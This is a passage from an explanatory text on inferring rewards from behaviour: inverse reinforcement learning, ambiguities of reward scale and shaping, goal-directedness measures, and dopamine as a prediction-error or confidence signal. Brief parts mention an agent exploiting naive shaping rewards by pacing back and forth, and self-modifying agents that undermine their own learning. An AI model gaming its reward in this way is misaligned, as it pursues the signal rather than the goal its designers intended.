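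An agent that judges modifications only by their immediate effect can also damage its ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies agents that edit themselves whenever they can prove that the edit immediately raises their utility. For example, an edit might let an agent fit its existing data better by using more complex models, but remove the limits on complexity that allow it to learn reliably from new data.

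## What can behaviour reveal about reward and inverse temperature?

So far the rewards were given, and the task was to work out values and behaviour from them. Someone who watches a person or an animal has the reverse problem of working out the goal from the choices.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. The observer usually knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor γ. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) points out that a reward function transfers better to new environments than a copied policy does. If an obstacle appears on the way from A to B in the two-state example, an agent that has learned the rewards can work out that it should now stay at A, whereas one that copied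 the policy will still try to move.

The first IRL methods, from around 2000, assumed that the agent was optimal. This assumption is too weak by itself, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The methods therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods use the Boltzmann-rational model, which assumes that the agent follows a softmax policy. Such an agent makes mistakes, but it makes those that lose a lot of reward less often than those that lose little.

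With this model, the observer can calculate how probable the observed choices are for each candidate reward function and β, and keep the candidates that fit best. Suppose the agent goes from A on 70 of 100 visits. The best candidates are those that satisfy

β [ Q(A, go) − Q(A, stay) ] = log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85

The original rewards come close to fitting the observed behaviour with β = 1, because the optimal action values differ by 0.86. But the observer has only one equation for four unknowns: β and the rewards for staying, for going and for being in B.

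### Different rewards, same policy

Suppose the rewards were 2, 0 and 6 instead of 1, 0 and 3. All the values would double, and the difference between going and staying would be 1.72. With β = 0.5, the agent would still go with probability 0.70. Observing more visits to A would not distinguish the two cases, because behaviour depends only on β times the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the ambiguity between reward scale and inverse temperature unproblematic, since doubling the rewards does not change the ranking of policies. But it matters when comparing people. If Anna chooses option A 85% of the time and Ben chooses it 70% of the time, Anna may care twice as much about the rewards as Ben does, or she may care equally and choose more accurately.

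A second ambiguity changes the rewards more thoroughly. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied this change, known as potential-based shaping. Along any path, the discounted additions are

[ γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ] + γ [ γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ] + γ² [ γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) ] + … = −Φ(s₀)

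Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains. The value of a state s therefore falls by Φ(s) under every policy. The action values in that state all fall by the same amount, so their differences and the softmax probabilities don't change. The table shows two ways of shaping the two-state example.

| | Original rewards | Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10 | Φ = V\* |
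|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in A | 1 | 1 | −0.86 |
| Reward for going to B | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Average reward in B | 3 | −2.5 | 0 |
| V\*(A) | 18.62 | 18.62 | 0 |
| V\*(B) | 20.69 | 10.69 | 0 |
| Q\*(A, go) − Q\*(A, stay) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With the original rewards, the agent goes to B because it likes being there. In the middle column, it enjoys the trip but dislikes the destination. In the last column, it has no interest in B and only dislikes staying in A. All three agents behave identically, so an observer can't tell from their choices which rewards they have. In the last column, the future is worth zero whatever the agent does, so γ has no effect, and an agent that cares only about its next reward would make the same choices. An observer who doesn't know γ therefore can't infer it from these choices either.

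Once β and γ are fixed, softmax choices in one environment determine the average rewards up to shaping. If two reward functions lead to the same softmax policy, their action values in each state s differ by an amount Φ(s) that is the same for every action. The state values then also differ by Φ(s), and solving the Bellman equation for the reward shows that the average rewards differ by the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), averaged over next states s′.

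Designers can use shaping to give a learning agent hints without changing its goal. If they reward every step towards the exit of a maze but do not penalise steps back, the agent can earn reward by walking back and forth. Basing the shaping rewards on a potential that rises towards the exit prevents this, because the agent then loses reward for each step back. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the agent's goal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

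Watching an agent learn does not always remove the ambiguity. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards based on a potential function with one that receives only the original rewards but starts with action values based on the same function. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. An observer who sees a new learner head for B may therefore be unable to tell whether it receives a reward for reaching B or started with high value estimates for actions that lead there.

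### Observing several environments

Behaviour in several tasks can narrow down the reward function, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability* (2022) notes, citing earlier work. Suppose again that an obstacle blocks the way to B four times out of five. An agent with the original rewards should now stay in A, but one that loses 0.86 for staying and nothing for going would keep trying to leave, so the observer can tell the two reward functions apart.

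This works only if the reward for an action doesn't depend on where the action leads. If the reward can depend on that, the shaping formula gives −1.86 to an attempt that fails and leaves the agent in A, so the shaped agent stays too and the two agents behave alike again. To tell them apart, the observer has to restrict what the reward can depend on, or see the agent act with a different discount factor. The observer can't separate the scale of the rewards from β, whatever environments they choose.

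### Irrational planners

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. With a positive β, the action an agent takes most often must have the highest value, so the model treats a habitual mistake as a preference. For example, the agent with hyperbolic discounting prefers 15 on day 12 when asked on day 0 but takes 10 on day 10. An observer who assumes a constant γ must treat one of these choices as a random mistake, even if the agent repeats both every month.

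Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who does not know how rational the agent is. The observer has to infer both the agent's reward function and its planner, a function that turns a reward function into a policy and captures all of the agent's skill and biases. Any reward function can then explain any policy if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

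Scientists often deal with such freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes down the planner and the reward. They then describe three explanations that fit any policy:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises the next reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else
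- a planner that minimises the next reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else

A few lines of code can construct each of these from the policy, and the policy is easy to compute from any planner and reward that produce it. All three explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest one possible. The same holds for the reverse of the correct explanation, which needs only two extra minus signs. If a person tries to maximise R, one can equally describe her as trying, with the same skill and biases, to minimise −R.

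An explanation that people would find reasonable needs much more detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the sizes of such effects. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and with the order in which questions are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable explanation is probably far from the shortest.

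The conjecture is open to doubt, because the proof shows that the three degenerate explanations are at most a little longer than the shortest one, not that they are shorter than the correct one. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation that is just 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times more probable. If the brain does contain something like a goal and a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain them too, and a degenerate explanation would then have to include that program plus its own extra lines. This argument is much weaker against the reversed explanation, because minus signs add very few bits.

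More data cannot rule out the reversed explanation either, in which the agent minimises −R, because this is the same as maximising R and predicts the same behaviour in every environment. The observer has to add an assumption, for example that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observations alone cannot establish them. Some researchers assume a particular bias, such as hyperbolic discounting or a short planning horizon, and estimate its strength together with the preferences. Another proposal is to start with a softmax planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

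People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, which suggests that they share many assumptions of this kind. A follow-up post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, stresses that the purpose of inferring preferences is to satisfy them, not merely to predict behaviour. A degenerate explanation would predict behaviour just as well. The choice of explanation matters when someone acts on the inferred reward, because a machine that maximised the reversed reward would do the person as much harm as it could.

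### Exchanging beliefs for desires

IRL normally assumes that the agent knows the true transition probabilities. If the observer has to infer the agent's beliefs as well, she can explain the same behaviour with different combinations of beliefs and desires. The post *probability is real and value is complex* illustrates this with a traveller choosing between two paths. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The traveller considers both worlds equally likely.

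Choose a number k and replace every utility u by u/(1 + ku). To compensate, multiply the probability of each outcome by 1 + ku, and then divide by the total so that the probabilities for each path still add up to 1. The factors 1 + ku cancel in the expected utility, which changes from E to

E / (1 + kE)

This expression increases with E if 1 + ku is positive for every outcome, so the new agent ranks the paths as before. The table uses k = −½.

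| Path and outcome | Original probability | Original utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, golden city | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 2.00 |
| Left, swamp | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| Right, badlands | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Right, village | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The original traveller expects 0.25 from the left path and −0.25 from the right. The new one expects 0.29 and −0.22, so both travellers go left. But the new traveller thinks the left path probably leads to a swamp, and accepts the risk because the city is worth twice as much to him as to the original traveller.

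This exchange is called a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, whose decision theory permits it. Rosas and colleagues treat it as one of several ways to shift the description of an agent between probabilities and returns. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) interprets it as a formal statement of the old philosophical problem that behaviour underdetermines what people believe and want.

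However, the new traveller's beliefs are odd. Going left makes him think he is probably in the second world, and going right makes him think he is probably in the first, although his choice doesn't affect which world he is in. We can rule him out if we assume that a choice is no evidence about the world. Unlimited utilities also rule him out, according to *subjective naturalism in decision theory savage vs jeffrey*. If outcomes can be arbitrarily good and bad, 1 + ku is negative for some outcome unless k is zero.

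An observer could also offer both travellers a choice between an outcome of utility 0 and a fair coin toss between the golden city and the badlands. If they believe the stated odds, the original traveller is indifferent and the new one takes the gamble, which he values at 0.67. Without such tests, the observer may mistake a false belief for an unusual desire, for example by concluding that a man who walks to a closed shop enjoys the walk, when in fact he thinks the shop is open.

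### Measuring goal-directedness

We can ask how well a given goal predicts an agent's behaviour, rather than which goal the agent has. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

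The calculation starts with a utility function and the softmax policies for it at every β, including negative ones. In a problem with several steps, these policies use soft values with an entropy bonus. Each is the most random policy that reaches its level of expected utility, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. MEG is the average log probability that the best-predicting policy gives to the agent's actions, minus the figure for random guessing. With n actions available at every step,

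MEG = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

where the average is over the agent's actual behaviour.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and runs towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A softmax policy approaches the cheese with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2β)), which is 0.8 when β = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's choices under this policy is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69, and one that ignores the cheese has 0.

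These numbers measure evidence for the goal against chance. At 0.19 per run, 20 runs typically favour the goal by a factor of almost 50. Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves MEG unchanged, so MEG avoids the scale ambiguity.

A mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also has a MEG of 0.19, with β = −log 2, and one that always runs away has a MEG of 0.69. A mouse has to respond to where the cheese is to avoid it reliably, so MEG measures how closely the behaviour depends on the cheese, not whether the mouse wants it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving MEG a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance. This separates pursuit of the cheese from avoidance, but the reversed explanation remains possible, so the sign doesn't show whether a mouse that avoids cheese dislikes it or is perversely bad at getting what it likes.

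The result also depends on which outcomes the utility function may refer to. Any deterministic policy has the maximum MEG if the utility function can reward the agent's own actions, as in the second degenerate explanation above. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility functions over outcomes. But the utility function that predicts best may still not be the true one. They tested optimal agents in a grid with a cliff and a goal region of one to four squares. As the region grew, MEG for the true reward fell, because more policies did well by chance. When an algorithm could choose the utility function, MEG stayed high. The agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the reward they were maximising.

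An observer can also mistake a means for an end. Suppose a mouse can affect its supply of cheese only by pressing a lever. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, MEG for the lever is at least as high as MEG for the cheese. Someone who sees only the lever presses can't tell whether the mouse values the lever for its own sake.

### Noise, information cost or confidence

MEG uses β only to find the best prediction, but psychologists often treat it as a measurement of the person. Earlier derivations of softmax and the precision update of active inference suggest that β could reflect the size of random variations in the agent's valuations, the penalty for departing from its habits, or its confidence that it will reach its goal.

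All three can fit the same choices, but they lead to different predictions when the situation changes. The table starts with an agent that takes the better of two actions with probability 0.70 because that action is worth 0.86 more and β = 1. The agent's habit is to take both equally often.

| Reading of β | All payoffs double | Deliberation becomes harder | Actions make half as much difference |
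|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of a fixed size | 0.85 | No change, unless the valuations become noisier | 0.61 |
| Fixed price per nat of information | 0.85 | Closer to the habit if the price rises | 0.61 |
| Fixed limit on information | 0.70 | Closer to the habit if the limit falls | 0.70 |
| Confidence, with ω inferred | A smaller change than with a fixed β if ω falls | No change, unless the agent expects worse results | More random than with a fixed β if its goal is now out of reach |

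Doubling the payoffs does not distinguish noise from a fixed penalty per nat for departing from habit, but time pressure can if the agent has a strong habit. The earlier agent, whose habit is to go from A one time in ten, goes with probability 0.21 at β = 1. If time pressure doubles its penalty per nat, the probability falls to 0.15, further from an even split. Doubling the noise of an agent without such a habit lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.61, closer to an even split.

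A sharper test of whether β represents confidence is to make every option worse by the same amount. Choice probabilities should stay the same if β reflects noise or an information cost, but choices should become more random if it represents confidence, as in the earlier active inference example.

There is some evidence that β changes with the situation and so is not a fixed trait. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, people made choices that could bring wins and losses, while the experimenters varied the random noise and volatility of these outcomes. The fitted β was lower when wins or losses were noisier (F(1,345) = 25.3 for wins and 55.7 for losses, both p < 0.001), but volatility had no significant effect. This result fits the confidence reading, but also a simpler one, in which noisy outcomes make people's estimates of value less accurate and the resulting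 errors lower the fitted β.

### Does β carry over between tasks?

If β measured something stable about a person, it should be similar across tasks. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* with 291 participants aged 8 to 30, who each completed three learning tasks in one session.

In the butterfly task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was correct 70% of the time. In the box task, one of two boxes had a 75% chance of containing a gold coin, and the better box changed without warning. In the third task, the feedback was reliable, but participants had to remember between two and five associations at once. The best model for this task used a different parameter for random choice, the probability of a random lapse.

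The average of 1/β was 0.33 in the box task and 0.095 in the butterfly task. At these averages, someone who values one option 0.5 more than another would choose it with probability 0.82 in the box task and above 0.99 in the butterfly task. This and the other fitted parameters differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. Eckstein and colleagues suggest that the box task called for more exploration because the better box kept changing.

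People's relative positions were more stable. After controlling for age, a participant's noise parameter in the butterfly task predicted the one in the box task with a standardised coefficient of 0.28, and the one in the memory task with 0.19. The coefficient between the box and memory tasks was 0.039, which was not significant. Imperfect estimation could cause such low coefficients, so the researchers also simulated agents with the same parameters in every task. Human correlations for the noise parameters were significantly below those of the simulated agents in two of the three pairs of tasks.

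The noise parameters fell with age in a similar way in all the tasks. They also correlated with missed trials and slow, variable responses. So β may partly measure how well someone is paying attention, a possibility that none of the three readings includes.

A newer study, *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (Pike, Board and colleagues, 2026), obtained similar results with adults. In it, 548 people completed five tasks online, and 115 of them repeated the tasks two weeks later. The researchers could recover most parameters accurately from simulated data. Most were also fairly stable over the two weeks, with an average reliability of 0.43, or 0.64 when a joint model allowed for estimation error.

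Across tasks, the strongest correlation between two parameters that act like an inverse temperature was 0.23, or 0.35 with the joint model. Even at 0.35, the parameter in one task accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Pike and colleagues also looked for common factors behind all the parameters, and one group consisted of inverse temperatures. But in the repeat data, a model that grouped the parameters by task fitted better, although neither model fitted well.

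The scale ambiguity affects these comparisons too, because a fitted β is the product of how accurately someone chooses and how much they care about a coin, a green tick or a few points. Someone who chooses equally accurately in two tasks but cares about only one of the prizes will have a different β in each. Low correlations therefore don't prove that accuracy itself is specific to each task. Neither study examined how each person's β changes when the payoffs in a task are scaled up, which would help to separate a fixed noise level from a fixed limit on information.

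## Does value cause behaviour or only describe it?

A fitted β can predict someone's choices without matching anything inside them, and so can a value function. If a woman always walks home by the shortest route, we can describe her as maximising a value function that rises as she gets closer. She may consult something like this function at every corner, or she may just follow habits and street signs, in which case the function only describes where they lead her.

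### The charge of circularity

Friston and colleagues think that explaining behaviour by value is close to a tautology, because optimal behaviour maximises value and value is the function that describes optimal behaviour. Saying that the woman took a turning because it had the highest value would then only repeat that she took it. In a 2014 paper on dopamine and decision-making, they reverse the explanation. An agent that minimises free energy occupies some states more often than others, and the states it occupies more often are the valuable ones. The value of a state is therefore a consequence of the behaviour that leads to it, "not its cause".

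The charge is fair when an observer infers a reward function from some choices and then uses it to explain the same choices. It fails when someone fixes the reward in advance. An experimenter who offers juice to a thirsty monkey knows what the reward is before the monkey chooses. The claim that the monkey maximises value would be false if it kept choosing the lever that brings less juice in the long run. Fixing the reward also lets us predict behaviour in new situations, such as when an obstacle blocks the way to B in the two-state example.

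However, an agent can maximise value without estimating it. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, demonstrated this with the mountain-car problem, in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one slope to gain the speed to climb another. Their simulated agent had no reward or value function. It expected to move in certain ways and acted to reduce the difference between expected and sensed motion. It still reproduced the policies that dynamic programming finds. Its designers had supplied the goal by specifying which states it should end up in.

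To show that value causes behaviour, one has to find something inside the agent that varies as value should, change it, and see whether behaviour changes too. Strictly, this would be an estimate of value, because the value of a state is an average of future rewards, which can't influence a present choice. An estimate can influence behaviour either because the agent compares estimates when it chooses or because earlier estimates guided its learning and left it with habits that no longer depend on them.

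Active inference can be circular in the same way. If we infer an agent's preferred states from where it goes, saying that it goes there because it prefers them explains nothing. Friston and colleagues answer that prior beliefs have an independent origin in slower processes, from learning to natural selection. But a defender of reward can equally say that natural selection made food rewarding, so this answer doesn't favour either theory.

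### Temporal-difference errors

The best-studied candidate for a value signal in the brain comes from temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto introduced in the 1980s. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe it as an extension of psychological models in which animals learn only when something surprises them. After moving from state s to s′ and receiving reward r, the agent calculates the error

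δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adds a fraction α of it, the learning rate, to V(s). The error compares the old estimate of the return from s with a newer one that includes an actual reward. If V satisfies the Bellman equation for the agent's policy, δ averages zero in every state, although chance can still make single errors positive or negative. The agent can therefore learn values without knowing the transition probabilities.

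Suppose a cue comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 follows after a short delay. Let the discount factor γ be 1, the learning rate α be ½, and all initial values be zero. The time before the cue keeps a value of zero because nothing then predicts when the cue will come.

| Trial | δ when the cue appears | δ when the delay starts | δ at the time of the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
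| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice withheld after training | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, and it raises the value of the delay to 0.5. On the second trial the start of the delay is therefore a pleasant surprise, which raises the value of the cue to 0.25. The prediction errors add up to 1 on every rewarded trial. Learning only moves them earlier, until the whole error occurs at the cue, which nothing predicts.

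The same rule explains blocking, an effect Leon Kamin discovered in rats. If a light already predicts the juice perfectly and the experimenter adds a tone, the rat learns little about the tone, because the juice arrives as predicted and δ is zero.

### Dopamine as an error signal

A small population of neurons in the midbrain releases dopamine, a chemical messenger, in many other parts of the brain. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these neurons signal δ. (Montague and two others later made the charge of circularity.) Their evidence came from recordings in macaques. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80% of the neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired no differently when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when it didn't. The first row of the table and the last two show the same pattern.

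Experimenters can also change a reward's value without inferring that value from choices. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of either food or sucrose solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release fell for whichever reward the rats had filled up on. After they had filled up on food, it also rose for sucrose. The original pattern returned once the rats were hungry again. This result answers the charge of circularity well, but it fits poorly with the simplest version of temporal-difference learning, in which a stored value changes only after new experience of the reward.

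Recordings can't show whether the signal has any effect. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues tested this by using light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment. The rats then learned about the redundant cue, as expected if the stimulation acted as a positive δ. Other researchers found that briefly silencing the neurons had the effect of a negative error. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes a similar experiment in monkeys. One image led to juice and another to the same juice plus stimulation of dopamine neurons. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the second image, and their dopamine neurons responded to it more strongly.

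Dopamine can change later choices, but this doesn't establish whether it affects a choice while the animal is making it. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual view, in which value passes from the reward to the cue and then motivates the animal to approach. If a burst of dopamine at the cue carried this value, an artificial burst should make the animal act. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* reports an experiment in which researchers activated or silenced dopamine neurons in mice, either when a visual stimulus appeared or when the outcome arrived. Learning depended on the error signal at the outcome, not on the predicted value signalled at the stimulus. Pan found that stimulation at the time of reward was enough to start and maintain reward seeking, but stimulation in place of a cue was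 not.

*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* argues for a more immediate effect, using mice that lick a spout when a cue leads them to expect a reward. If the mice receive extra rewards without warning, the cue still predicts its own reward equally well, so its value does not fall. But the time before the cue now has value too. If that value rises from 0 to 0.4 while the cue's value stays at 1, δ at the cue drops from 1 to 0.6. Mice lick less in such experiments, which suggests that licking follows δ rather than the cue's value. This could be consistent with Pan's result if dopamine strengthens a response that a real cue has prompted but can't prompt one without the cue.

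### Errors about more than reward

Rats also use dopamine to learn things that have no obvious connection with value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which, with and without rewards. If the stimulation had acted as the prediction error δ, it should have added value to the preceding cues. The cues gained no value, but the rats learned to associate them with the events that followed.

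In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (2022), Seitz, Hoang and colleagues gave rats a cue after the reward instead of before it. Rats normally learn from this order both to link the cue to the particular reward and to treat it as a sign of the reward's absence. Silencing dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue abolished both kinds of learning. The researchers concluded that dopamine errors act as a general teaching signal. Dudhabhate and Costa add that dopamine neurons can respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, even though value expressed as a single number would hardly change.

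If dopamine teaches animals which events follow which, an animal does not need to store a value for the cue. It could remember that the cue leads to sucrose and judge how good sucrose would be now, which would explain why filling up on sucrose has such a quick effect. Value could still cause the animal's behaviour, but the animal would calculate it when needed instead of learning it through δ.

Researchers have also defended the original theory by changing how the brain might represent value. In 2013, a group found that dopamine release climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. With no reward on the way, value should rise by a factor of 1/γ at each step, which makes γV(s′) equal to V(s) and δ equal to zero. But suppose the brain's estimate is the square of the true value. Then

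δ = γ (V/γ)² − V² = (1/γ − 1) V²

which is positive and grows as the reward gets closer. The repair is simple, and perhaps too easy, since a theory that allows any transformation of value can fit many different signals. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found a condition that such repairs now have to explain, because the ramps appear only when the time between trials is short relative to the trials themselves.

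### Learning backwards from rewards

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) make a more radical proposal that drops δ altogether. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, they suggest that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. Suppose a cue appears 100 times, and juice follows it 50 times and never comes without it. The probability that juice follows the cue is 0.5, while the probability that the cue preceded the juice is 1. An animal that also knows how common cues and rewards are can use Bayes' rule to calculate the first probability from the second.

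If the animal also receives 50 drops of juice without a cue, the forward probability stays at 0.5, but the backward probability falls from 1 to 0.5. Garr, Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of uncued rewards in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, using rats that had learned to associate two cues with two different foods. When one of the foods also arrived without a cue, the rats approached less in response to the cue for that food. A model of causal learning fitted the dopamine data better than standard reinforcement learning.

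This result does not rule out temporal-difference learning in general, because unannounced rewards also make the time before the cue more valuable and so reduce δ. Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, gave some mice the extra rewards without warning and others the extra rewards after a second cue. The original cue preceded the same share of rewards in both groups, but licking and dopamine responses to it fell only when the extra rewards came without warning.

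Qian and colleagues reproduced this pattern with temporal-difference learning once the model had a suitable representation of the time between trials. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as alike. If every reward follows some cue, the backward probability for "a cue" stays at 1, which could protect the original association. Each explanation assumes something about how mice classify either time or cues. Independently testing what the mice treat as the same state would help more than fitting another model to the same data.

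The speed at which animals learn is stronger evidence for retrospective learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to associate a short tone with sucrose. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and the other 600 seconds.

| Measure | 60-second interval | 600-second interval |
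|---|---|---|
| Pairings per day | 50 | 6 |
| Trials before the mice licked in response to the tone | 94 | 8.8 |
| Trials before dopamine responded to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |

With a tenfold longer wait, the mice learned about ten times as much from each trial. Both groups needed about the same total training time, so nine out of ten pairings in the group with the shorter wait made no measurable difference to when the mice learned. The researchers found the same proportion with intervals of 30 and 300 seconds, and a similar one when mice learned to fear a tone that came before a shock.

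In the retrospective model, the amount an animal learns from each reward grows with the time since the last one. Temporal-difference learning usually treats the learning rate α as a free parameter, so it can fit either group but does not explain this rule. This favours the retrospective model, though one could also make α proportional to the interval and leave the prediction error δ unchanged. The experiment shows more about the speed of dopamine-based learning than about what the dopamine signal represents.

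### Dopamine as precision

In active inference, dopamine signals ω, the agent's confidence that its actions will bring about the outcomes it prefers. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2014) tested this with a version of the offer game. Participants could accept a first offer of 9 to 15 pence or 29 to 35 pence, or wait, which could raise the offer to 80 pence or lose it. Games lasted four or eight rounds, and the high offer became less likely as a game went on. The researchers recruited 26 people, excluded two who missed too many decisions, and trained participants on the odds for an hour before scanning their brains.

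Participants waited longer when they had less to lose. In the long games, they accepted a low initial offer after 5.2 rounds on average and a higher one after 3.0. A model using the active inference score, which includes an entropy term, explained 81% of the variance in these choices, while a model using expected utility alone explained 78%. The active inference model did better for 21 of the 24 people, and a formal comparison gave a probability above 0.99 that it was the more common of the two in the population.

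That comparison supports the entropy term but provides little evidence about precision, because the researchers did not compare a model that infers ω with one that keeps β fixed. The evidence for precision comes from the scans. Activity in the part of the midbrain that contains most dopamine neurons rose and fell with the model's value of ω for each round. In the ventral tegmental area, one of the two regions in this part of the midbrain, the relation remained significant when the analysis also included expected value and the current offer (p = 0.035 and 0.039 at two points). Neither variable had a significant effect of its own.

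Schwartenbeck and colleagues did not test δ as a rival explanation. They argue that prediction errors are part of learning, and that their participants had nothing left to learn. But a person who knows the odds can still be surprised. If waiting is worth 40 pence to her and the offer jumps to 80, δ is 40, whether or not she learns from it. Including expected value and the current offer in the analysis doesn't control for δ, because they are levels and δ is a change. The change in ω, the corresponding measure for precision, had no effect that survived the correction for multiple tests. In addition, brain scans measure blood flow, which is only an indirect sign of dopamine.

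The two theories are hard to separate because ω rises with the expected score. Friston and colleagues list dopamine findings that precision would explain, including the evidence that first suggested δ. A cue that predicts a reward raises confidence, a reward that was already certain does not, and the absence of an expected reward lowers it.

| Finding | Dopamine as δ | Dopamine as precision |
|---|---|---|
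| The response moves from the reward to the cue | Fits | Fits |
| Firing drops when an expected reward fails to arrive | Fits | Fits |
| Stimulation during a predicted reward restores learning about a blocked cue | Fits | Needs an added role in learning |
| Midbrain activity follows confidence in people who know the odds | Not tested against δ | Fits |
| People who lose dopamine neurons in Parkinson's disease have trouble starting movements | Needs an added role in action | Fits |
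| Neurons respond when a different reward of similar size arrives | Needs several kinds of error | Needs something beyond confidence in reaching the goal |

The stimulation experiments are the best evidence for separating the two accounts, because they change dopamine directly. If dopamine signalled only confidence, extra dopamine at the moment of choice should make the animal choose its favoured action more consistently and leave later choices unchanged. In mice, roughly the opposite happened. Parkinson's disease, however, seems to support the confidence account. Friston and colleagues suggest that when ω is close to zero, all action sequences seem equally good and the patient can't settle on one. Dopamine may well do both jobs, perhaps through different neurons. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons with different targets have different activity patterns, many of which do not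 look like prediction errors.

### Artificial agents that search with a value network

Engineers designed some artificial agents so that value estimates cause their behaviour. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, has a neural network that estimates the expected result from any position and gives a probability to each move. Before moving, the program searches through continuations and averages the estimates for the positions it reaches. It explores moves with high averages more often and usually plays the one it has explored most. If an engineer replaced all the estimates with the same number, the program would rely mostly on its move probabilities and play worse.

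Even here, the network's estimate of a position's value causes the behaviour, not the true value. If the network overrates a position, the program heads for it and may lose. An observer could predict that move from the network's estimates, but would get it wrong by assuming that the program maximises true expected results.

Other agents have no such component. A common way to train a policy is to let it act, record the return G that follows, and change the network's weights θ by

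θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

where the last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. The return only sets the size and sign of the change. Engineers often train a second network, called a critic, to estimate V and then use δ in place of G, much as dopamine may work in the brain. When training is over, they can delete a separate critic and the policy will behave exactly as before. Value has then shaped the agent's behaviour without taking any part in its choices.

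### Is reward the trained agent's goal?

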